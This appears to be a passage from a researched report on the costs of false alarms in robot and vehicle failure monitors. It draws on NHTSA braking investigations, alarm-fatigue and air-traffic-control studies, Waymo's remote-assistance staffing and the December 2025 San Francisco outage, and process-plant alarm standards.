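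Every failure in *RESCUE* was a timeout, which wastes time and requires a reset but does no other harm. Real robots can also break a plate, burn out a motor or injure someone, and the calculation leaves out such damage. Its low limits therefore apply to failures that do little harm, and would be a poor guide for a drone over a crowd. The calculation also covers only two policies in simulation, and the researchers assumed the losses instead of measuring them on working robots.

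The formula can include damage. Suppose each failure without an alarm causes damage worth D resets, and an alarm prevents it. The saving per detected failure rises by D. The cost per completed task without a monitor also rises, by D × p/(1 − p), because each completed task comes with 0.159 failures on average. The break-even rate becomes

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × [c(T − t) + D] / [1 − c(S − u) + C + D × p/(1 − p)].

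With the other OpenVLA-OFT values unchanged, this gives:

| Damage per missed failure, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 5 | 34.9% |

The monitor that stopped 7.25% of good runs would become worth using once a missed failure caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets. As the damage grows, the break-even rate approaches d, which is 87.9% here. If failures are extremely damaging, almost any monitor that raises alarms more often in bad runs than in good ones is worth using, even if it stops most good runs.

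The alarm has to come before the damage, however. In the simulation, the arm usually dropped an object a few dozen steps after an early horizon, so an alarm at step 133 would often be too late to save something fragile. If only half of the correct alarms prevented the damage, the damage would have to be about 1.3 times as bad as a reset before this monitor was worth using.

False alarms can also cause damage, as they do in vehicles that brake by themselves. If a missed failure and a false alarm each cause damage worth one reset, the extra reset in the denominator lowers the break-even rate from 10.9% to 6.3%, and the same monitor loses money again.

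### Needless braking on public roads

Automated braking systems generally respond to a predicted collision, not to a predicted loss of control, but they show what can happen when a machine acts physically on a danger that isn't there. A car that slows without reason endangers mainly the people behind it. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

delay × speed lost.

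If the driver behind brakes 1.5 seconds after the car in front, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres when the car in front slows by 15 miles per hour, and by about 20 metres when it stops from 30 miles per hour. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 70 miles per hour has about 63 metres, but a motorcyclist close behind a car in a city may have less than 10.

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints over nine months about cars that braked unexpectedly at highway speeds, often repeatedly on one drive. The investigation lasted more than four years. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), it eventually covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, none of which involved a crash.

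In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was empty. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows on them. The braking came from the driver-assistance features that control speed, not from the separate emergency braking system. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

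NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard. It said that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. It also said that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

The Tesla figures can't provide a false-alarm rate, because nobody counted the needless braking that went unreported, and complaints rose when the problem was in the news. They do show that a moderate, short intervention can be wrong many thousands of times without a known crash. But those cars had drivers, who typically pressed the accelerator to speed up again, and an empty robotaxi or delivery robot has nobody to do that.

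Emergency braking is a more severe intervention, and the allegations about it are more serious. In April 2024, NHTSA expanded an investigation of needless emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, listing 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, which covers the Honda Insight and Passport, lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries among an estimated 295,125 cars. These are allegations from the start of an investigation phase, so they don't establish that a false alarm caused each crash.

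### Robotaxis and the people around them

For robotaxis, regulators have linked sudden braking to collisions more firmly. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) analyses data that include 7,632 hard-braking events by vehicles from Cruise, then a robotaxi company. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. That is about one crash for every 763 events. The events include every stop above a certain severity, whether or not it was necessary, so this ratio doesn't measure the risk of a false alarm.

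NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar problem at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Zoox's fleet of 258 vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA opened the case after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox vehicles that braked suddenly.

According to the recall notice, a Zoox vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Braking in front of the motorcyclist makes a rear-end collision more likely because it takes away space the motorcyclist needs. Cruise's recall also mentioned wrong predictions about vehicles following closely. For such alarms, a better intervention, such as continuing at the same speed, would help more than a better threshold.

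Both companies changed their software, and both investigations ended with recalls. The evidence of improvement that NHTSA cites came from the manufacturers. Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after the updates, and Zoox's data showed that the incidents had been resolved.

A false alarm creates a different risk when it makes a robotaxi stop and stay where it is. At the start of the Cruise investigation, IndustryWeek reported that immobilised cars had become "unexpected roadway obstacles", in NHTSA's words, and had stranded passengers in unsafe places. NHTSA later found no crash or injury in the cases it reviewed. It judged that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether others can see it, which automatic hazard lights make easier. A stop that is safe at the kerb may therefore be dangerous around a blind bend.

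Crash figures also leave out people hurt inside the vehicle when there is no collision. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total at 24 or more injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. The injured were test drivers for Zoox and for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

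BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* says that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. According to SlashGear, Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, including when the system had detected something incorrectly.

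Some of this braking may have been necessary, so we can't attribute every injury to a false alarm. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* also reports that injuries rose as the companies expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. The records don't include the number of miles or needless stops, so we can't calculate an injury rate from them. They do show that a hard stop can injure someone badly enough to miss months of work, even when the road behind is empty.

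## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who receive them?

An alarm sent to a person is useful only if that person still responds to it. Alarm fatigue is a familiar problem in hospitals. *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue* (Jacques and Williams, 2016) attributes it to busy workers becoming desensitized to frequent alerts.

### Why people stop responding

The term "alarm fatigue" covers several processes, including loss of trust. People who see a monitor make mistakes come to regard it as unreliable, and may then doubt its correct alarms too.

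Another is probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms that have proved true. If a quarter of the alarms are real, they answer about a quarter of them. This is usually a poor strategy. Suppose it takes 1 minute to check an alarm, and every real alarm that goes unanswered causes 60 minutes of downtime. If a quarter of the alarms are real, answering them all costs 1 minute per alarm and ignoring them all costs an average of 15. Answering a random quarter costs

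0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 15 = 11.5 minutes,

which is nearly as bad as ignoring them all.

Ignoring alarms can also be sensible. If only one alarm in 100 is real, ignoring an alarm loses 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes to check. In the earlier fleet example, where 1.9% of alarms were real, ignoring one would lose about 1.1 minutes, nearly the same as checking. Telling the supervisors of such a fleet to be more diligent would do little good, because checking would save so little time.

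Overload can occur without any false alarms, because a supervisor who receives real alarms faster than anyone could handle them has to leave some unanswered. Habituation is a separate effect in which people pay less attention to a sound they hear repeatedly, even if it is always correct. A chime that marks every completed delivery could have this effect.

These processes need different remedies. A more accurate monitor can restore trust and give people more reason to answer each alarm. Overload requires fewer alarms or more staff. A new alarm sound might help with habituation, but people who have good reason to distrust the monitor will soon distrust the new sound too.

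### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm calls for it, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alarm. For example, a supervisor complies by checking on a robot at every alarm, and relies on the monitor by doing other work between alarms.

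In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are real, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. These shares can differ greatly. The fleet's monitor was silent in 94,910 missions, and only five of those ended in a loss of control. Its supervisors would therefore have excellent reason to relax when no alarm sounded, even though they would have little reason to hurry when one did.

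If people followed this logic, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. A supervisor who received many false alarms would respond more slowly to each one but would still get other work done between alarms.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials.

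One group had no help with the gauge. The other three each had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice. One group's aid was always right, another's was prone to false alarms and the third's was prone to misses. Both unreliable aids were right in 48 of 80 trials (60%), and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Real alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response time | Sensitivity |
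|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Response times are for failures the aid announced or, in the group without an aid, for the corresponding failures. Sensitivity measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

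Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took almost twice as long to respond to a real failure as students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the real alarms, and Dixon and colleagues infer that the students checked the gauge before answering. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid tended to miss failures instead answered its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

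The false alarms also seem to have made this group's students rely less on their aid. It never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. But their average joystick error before any alarm was 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect aid and 131 in the group with no aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The error was 182 in the group whose aid was prone to misses, and the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance.

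Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until later, if at all, so false alarms may lower their trust in the whole system more than misses do. Another possible cause is the number of interruptions, since the aid prone to false alarms gave 72 alerts in 80 trials and the aid prone to misses gave only 8.

In this experiment, false alarms harmed people's performance more than misses did. On a robot, a miss could still be worse because it can lead to a crash. The experiment also had only eight students in each group, and failures were far more common than they would be in a working fleet.

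Experiments with simulated drones gave similar but weaker results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where pilots looked during a demanding mission. When false alarms were frequent, pilots looked more at the system gauges and less at their other tasks, but the experiment had too little statistical power for a firm conclusion.

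Other work gives a less clear picture of how false alarms affect reliance. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. When a larger share of alarms were real, people more often acted on them without checking (regression slope 0.74). When silence was more often correct, people relied on it more often (slope 0.89). In a further experiment with five groups of 25 people, participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence independently, as Meyer's analysis predicts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that an alert system with four false alarms for every miss helped people, while systems prone to misses hindered them.

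The better-established effect is therefore that people comply less with alarms. False alarms also seem to stop people from relaxing when the monitor is silent, but only in some tasks.

### Does an aid have to be right 70% of the time?

A common rule of thumb, from a 2007 review of human-factors studies by Wickens and Dixon, is that an imperfect aid stops helping people once it is right less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues checked this figure for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012), using a more rigorous analysis of 12 studies. They estimated 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with a much lower limit.

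In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley later tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's ability to detect signals, but the 60% aid did not. This is consistent with aids ceasing to help when their accuracy falls below a limit somewhere between 60% and 85%. But participants used even the two better aids poorly, performing well below the best they could have achieved with them.

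The rule is of little use for robots because it counts every correct silence as "right", and a robot that seldom fails produces many of them. The fleet's monitor was right in 95% of missions, although only 1.9% of its alarms were real. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of missions. The aid that slowed the students down was right only 60% of the time, yet 40 of its 72 alarms (56%) were real.

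Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large number of cases where it correctly gave no warning, and below the interval when they counted none. They also looked for a minimum share of alarms that should be real, which would be a more useful target for a robot, but the studies showed no reliable relationship between that share and how much the aid helped.

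### What the hospital figures mean for robots

Jacques and Williams report that 80% to 99% of alarms from electrocardiogram (ECG) monitors, which track the heart's electrical activity, are false or clinically insignificant. A poorly attached electrode, for example, can make the monitor indicate an irregular heartbeat that isn't there. Other alarms are accurate but require no treatment. A better sensor would reduce the false alarms, but reducing the insignificant ones would require different alarm limits.

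A robot fleet could have both problems. A loose cable might produce readings like those of a failing motor, and a monitor might correctly detect a wobble that the robot would have recovered from on its own. Both count as false alarms here.

The hospital range shows that an organisation can keep using a safety-critical alarm system for years even though most of its alarms need no response. It can't be used to predict what share of a robot's alarms will be false, since that depends on the monitor, its threshold and how often the robot fails. It also doesn't show how many patients were harmed because someone ignored a real alarm. The range comes from four studies dating from 1994 to 2010, and most nurses also handle alarms from several kinds of device.

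Some of the hospital remedies might also work for robots. Many hospitals leave their monitors on the manufacturer's settings, which may not suit the patient. Someone with chronic lung disease might have a normal blood-oxygen level of 88%, low enough to set off an alarm meant for healthy adults. A clinician could lower that patient's alarm limit to 80%, if treatment would begin at that level. Similarly, a robot's monitor could use that robot's own healthy readings as its reference.

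In one hospital study, lowering the blood-oxygen alarm limit to 88% and waiting 15 seconds before notifying anyone reduced alarms by more than 80%. A similar delay would suit a robot arm that has paused safely, but not a drone that is losing control.

### Alerts for people who supervise several robots

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark studied how alerts affect people who supervise several robots (*Show Me What's Wrong*, 2024). They analysed results from 21 novices, mostly students, who each watched three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its planned path. Six seconds later, it either stopped or returned to the path by itself, unless the participant had already redirected it. In half of the sessions, a list beside the map also showed a warning symbol for each drifting robot.

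With six robots to watch, the warnings shortened the average reaction time by 2.1 seconds and reduced the median number of complete stops from two to zero. With three robots, they shortened reaction time by about one second and made no clear difference to the number of stops.

However, more than half of the participants said they used the map mainly to steer robots back after a warning, not to monitor them. One participant lost sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning and afterwards found that another had left its path. A supervisor who works this way could easily overlook a failure that the monitor misses.

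The researchers did not vary the number of false alarms. Every warning correctly reported that a robot was off its path, but some of those robots would have returned without help, which made their warnings insignificant in the hospital sense. Participants intervened anyway, and 17 of the 21 said they tried to redirect robots instead of waiting. They earned more points for robots on their path, and they could not tell which stray robots would recover.

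Each session lasted two and a half minutes, which is probably too short for alarm fatigue to develop. The study supports giving supervisors alerts, but it cannot show whether supervisors would still respond promptly after weeks of needless alerts.

### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers have long worked with frequent false alarms. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that these included real ones, or that responses took longer. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on nearly the same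 data, adds that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often at facilities with more false alerts.

The most likely explanation is that controllers watch the traffic themselves. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they didn't need the alert to discover the problem. When it did appear, they already knew enough to judge it. A person responsible for 20 delivery robots would probably know nothing about a robot's problem until its alarm sounded.

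More than half of the alerts were real, so even a controller who wanted to save time had good reason to check each one. That reason is much weaker for a fleet in which one alarm in 54 is real. Controllers are also trained professionals responsible for people's lives, unlike students in an hour-long experiment. The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Other estimates of useless alerts are higher. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates the share at 62% for the same kind of alert in high-altitude traffic and 91% for warnings that an aircraft is too low. These estimates are based partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. A correct alert can be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem, so the 62% does not contradict the 45%.

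*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports that 313 of the 315 alerts (99.4%) that controllers received in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. In 229 cases, the system had received two position signals from one aircraft and treated them as two aircraft about to collide.

No false or missed alert led to an incident in that period. But there were only two real alerts in 11 months, too few to tell whether controllers would respond to them reliably. Controllers also had other, more accurate warnings that alerted them to conflicts earlier. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said the false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said the false alerts made it harder to keep track of the traffic.

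### When people switch the alarm off

Seven of the 26 controllers said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Similarly, Jacques and Williams write that hospital patients and their relatives often find ways to silence the alarms in their rooms.

Many industrial machines stop when someone opens a guard door or interrupts a beam of light. If they also stop when nobody is in danger, workers lose production each time and may tape over the sensor or fit a spare magnet that makes an open door register as closed. Operators of a robot that stops at every false alarm have the same incentive to bypass its warning system.

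Bypassing a monitor does more harm than ignoring one alarm, because the protection stays off until someone restores it. Suppose engineers lower a threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of dangerous failures instead of 90%. If the extra false stops lead workers to bypass it for a tenth of the operating time, it will catch only 85.5%. The lower threshold would then make the machine less safe, although tests of the monitor alone would show an improvement.

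Punishing people who bypass a device doesn't remove their reason for bypassing it. Recording every override and the reason for it would be more useful, because engineers could see which stops people consider needless and correct the cause. In the West African case, better matching of the two position signals would remove nearly three-quarters of the alerts without the controllers having to change anything.

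### Which remedies work?

With likelihood alarms, the monitor shows how probable a failure is, for example with amber for "possible" and red for "probable", instead of sounding the same alarm for every score above the threshold. One of the Aalborg participants asked for something like this, an indication of how likely a drifting robot was to recover by itself.

The experimental results are disappointing, however. In her dissertation, Colcombe found that likelihood alerts did not offset the harm to people's other work from a lower threshold and more false alarms. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared yes-or-no advice with graded judgments and found similar performance with both. It also presented the aid's judgment as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio or a verbal description, and people used the advice inefficiently in every format.

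A related remedy is to tell people how accurate the alarms have been overall. Schuler found that people who received this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who learned from experience. This could help a new supervisor in the first few shifts, but it doesn't make the alarms more accurate.

Graded alarms may still be useful if the robot handles amber alarms by itself and calls a person only for red ones. The supervisor would then receive fewer alarms, a condition that the laboratory experiments on likelihood alarms did not test.

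There is less evidence that giving a reason with an alarm helps. Bahodi and colleagues recommend that designers explain what each robot can do and intends to do, but they did not compare alarms with and without an explanation. With a reason such as "gripper empty", the supervisor would at least know what to look for. Monitors that rely on AC1 or on detecting unfamiliar camera images could not give such a specific reason.

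Hospitals have had more success with reducing the number of alarms. One hospital that combined a team-based approach, broad staff training and an alarm-management committee had 43% fewer critical alarms. This figure and the 80% reduction mentioned earlier measure only the number of alarms, not whether staff responded better to those that remained. Removing types of alarm that never require action is still a sensible first step.

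Making the remaining alarms louder or more insistent can distract people from their other tasks. Colcombe found that sounds tended to pull people's attention quickly to the task with the alarm, at the expense of whatever else they were doing. A false alarm from one robot could therefore delay a supervisor's response to a real problem with another.

Letting people check the data behind each alarm is the best-supported way to keep them from ignoring real ones. In laboratory experiments where at most half of the alarms were real, most participants left many alarms unanswered, but far fewer did so when they could check the data. This held even when checking took more effort, although a heavy workload from other tasks changed how people responded. Schuler's meta-analysis shows that people check more often when the automation performs worse.

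Checking a warning takes time, as the students' slow responses show, so it suits robots that can wait safely. It also requires data that a person can interpret. A supervisor can see on camera that a gripper is empty, but few people could judge from a plot of rotor speeds whether a drone was about to lose control. A supervisor who can see only a list of warnings has nothing to check them against. Five of the Aalborg participants suggested showing the warnings on the map, where they could see at once whether a robot had left its path.

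## How many robots can one person watch, and what happens when alarms arrive together?

Even people who trust every alarm can handle only so many of them. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often each robot asks for attention and how long each request takes:

load = robots per person × alarms per robot per hour × hours per alarm.

At a load of 1, the person is busy all the time. If a supervisor watches 20 delivery robots that each raise an alarm every two hours, and each alarm takes three minutes to handle, the load is 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

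False alarms take up time just as real ones do. In the earlier fleet example, about 5% of missions set off an alarm, and nearly all of those alarms were false. Suppose each robot completes two missions an hour and each alarm takes five minutes to check. A supervisor with 59 robots would receive about six alarms an hour and spend half of every hour checking them. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% of good missions, the same supervisor could watch 274 robots without spending more time on alarms.

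### Waymo's 70 assistants and 3,000 cars

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who respond when a car requests help with how to proceed. Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, according to its letter to US Senator Edward Markey (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant.

The 70 people are those on duty at one time, so the ratio already allows for shifts. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, including any that are parked or charging, so each assistant has fewer than 43 cars on the road. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes the Event Response Team in the 70, and that team also deals with collisions, police and towing.

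Assume that a request takes 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour. The load reaches 1 when each car sends

120 / 43 ≈ 2.8 requests per hour.

The 70 assistants together could then answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants would reach this limit if the cars averaged one request every 2.8 miles, or 3.5 per ride.

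No public data show how close Waymo comes to the limit. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo does say that answering a car's question takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. Both would keep the staff's normal workload down.

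Each assistant at Waymo answers a request and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next one, without watching a particular group of cars. Watching 43 robots for signs of trouble is a different job, so we can't infer from the ratio whether one person could do it.

### What remote staff may do

Handling time also depends on what the staff are allowed to do. Waymo and Tesla described their rules in letters to Markey.

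| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | can suggest a path, which the car may reject | can give advice and change the car's path |
| Other commands | can answer questions, such as whether the car is empty or clean | can nudge the car a short distance, lock or unlock doors, restart systems and change the destination |
| Moving the car directly | specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | can take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

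As of February 2026, Waymo had never used its creeping function outside training.

Direct control can free a stuck car without sending a field team, but it takes one person's full attention. If one request in 20 required five minutes of remote driving and the rest still took 30 seconds, the average time per request would rise to 43.5 seconds. Waymo's 70 assistants would then be fully occupied at 1.9 requests per car per hour instead of 2.8.

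Remote operators can also cause harm through bad advice, even when they don't control the robot directly. According to Markey's office, a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but this one didn't. An operator with a long queue therefore can't safely save time by approving every request.

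### Why waits grow before everyone is busy

Requests arrive at uneven intervals, and an assistant can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. When several arrive at once, the assistant can clear the backlog only in the time left over from new requests. Ten waiting requests of 30 seconds each are five minutes of work. At a load of 0.5, the assistant has half of each minute to spare and clears them in about 10 minutes. At a load of 0.9, it takes about 50 minutes.

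If requests arrive at random and their handling times vary widely, standard queueing theory gives the average wait for one assistant working alone as

wait = handling time × load / (1 − load).

A shared pool does much better, because a request waits only when all 70 assistants are busy.

| Load | Requests per car per hour | Average wait, one assistant alone | Average wait, pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
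| 0.5 | 1.4 | 30 s | almost none |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 min | 0.1 s |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 min | 1.2 s |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 9.5 min | 4.9 s |

If every request took exactly 30 seconds, waits for the lone assistant would be half as long but would grow in the same way. With only 43 cars, the longest waits would also be somewhat shorter, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send more requests.

At a load of 0.95, the pool has only 3.5 assistants' worth of spare capacity, although its short waits can make a company confident that it has enough staff. If 800 cars each sent one extra request at the same moment, the pool would need nearly two hours to clear the backlog, compared with about 11 minutes at a load of 0.5. A staffing plan based on daily averages would miss this problem, because 800 requests are only 0.4% of what the pool can handle in a day.

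The queueing formulas assume that a request from one robot doesn't make a request from another more likely. A shared cause breaks this assumption. Ice can make every delivery robot in a district slip, and a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet within minutes. Monitors can also give false alarms together, for example when long gusts raise AC1 in every drone in the area.

### The San Francisco outage

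On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from an assistant and wait for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

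Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal volume and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions with no working signals, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

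Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it is not a count of unanswered requests. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

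City records suggest that the trouble began earlier and lasted longer than Waymo's timeline implies. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a fire crew met a Waymo car blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 pm. The agency identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

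The backlog also delayed emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests. A hotline for urgent calls needs its own staff, so that a surge in routine questions can't tie them up.

### Why 70 assistants may not have been enough

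The number of dark signals alone doesn't explain the backlog. At February 2026 staffing levels and 30 seconds per request, Waymo's assistants could answer 8,400 requests an hour, more than one for each of the 7,000 crossings Waymo counted over the whole day. Fewer assistants may have been on duty in December, or answers may have taken much longer. Waymo also matches each request with someone certified for that type, so many of the assistants on duty might not have been qualified to answer.

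Another possible reason is that the cars usually resolve these questions themselves but this time could not. They waited for a person while thousands of similar questions were arriving.

Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow far beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have had to free one car before an answer to the next could work. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which could have delayed both requests and answers.

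Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw the outage as a reason to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

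Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less help. At the March hearing, it described a new system for prioritizing problems, but declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

New state rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that public comment on the rules began in April 2025, before the outage, so they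 are not simply a reaction to it.

### What carries over to loss-of-control alarms

Waymo's cars were requesting confirmation, not warning that they were about to lose control, and most could stand still safely, except that they blocked traffic. The outage therefore doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for a monitor or evidence about how quickly people respond to a robot that is about to fall.

However, a shared cause can produce requests faster than people can answer them, whether the requests are about traffic lights or slipping wheels. Waiting would have worse consequences with loss-of-control alarms, and some robots, such as a drone in its last half-second of control, can't wait for a person at all.

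Much of the report from Markey's office covers communication delays, which averaged between about 0.1 and 0.3 seconds one way. These delays matter for remote driving, but they are negligible when a request waits minutes in a backlog.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Operators of refineries and power stations have faced the same problem for decades, because one failed pump can trigger alarms on every pipe and tank connected to it. Engineers design these plants' alarm systems with guidance from *Alarm Systems* (2024), published by the equipment users' association EEMUA and known as EEMUA 191, and from the American standard ISA-18.2.

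IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws on both to define an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them. It gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between these thresholds is a form of hysteresis.

According to ABB, an automation supplier, EEMUA 191 recommends a long-term average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another supplier, says fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should have more than ten alarms, and recommends action when more than 5% do. It attributes its limits to EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682.

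Many plants have exceeded these limits by a wide margin. The Energy Institute (2011) compares the recommended figures with those from industry.

| | Average alarms per day | Peak alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |

The 144 alarms a day recommended for a plant operator average six an hour, the same rate as for the supervisor with 59 robots. A Waymo assistant at full load would answer 120 requests an hour, 20 times as many. The two figures are hard to compare because a plant operator may have to find out why a pressure is rising, while a robotaxi may need only a yes or no. For loss-of-control alarms that a person has to diagnose, the plant limits are probably the better starting point, although they don't come from robot fleets.

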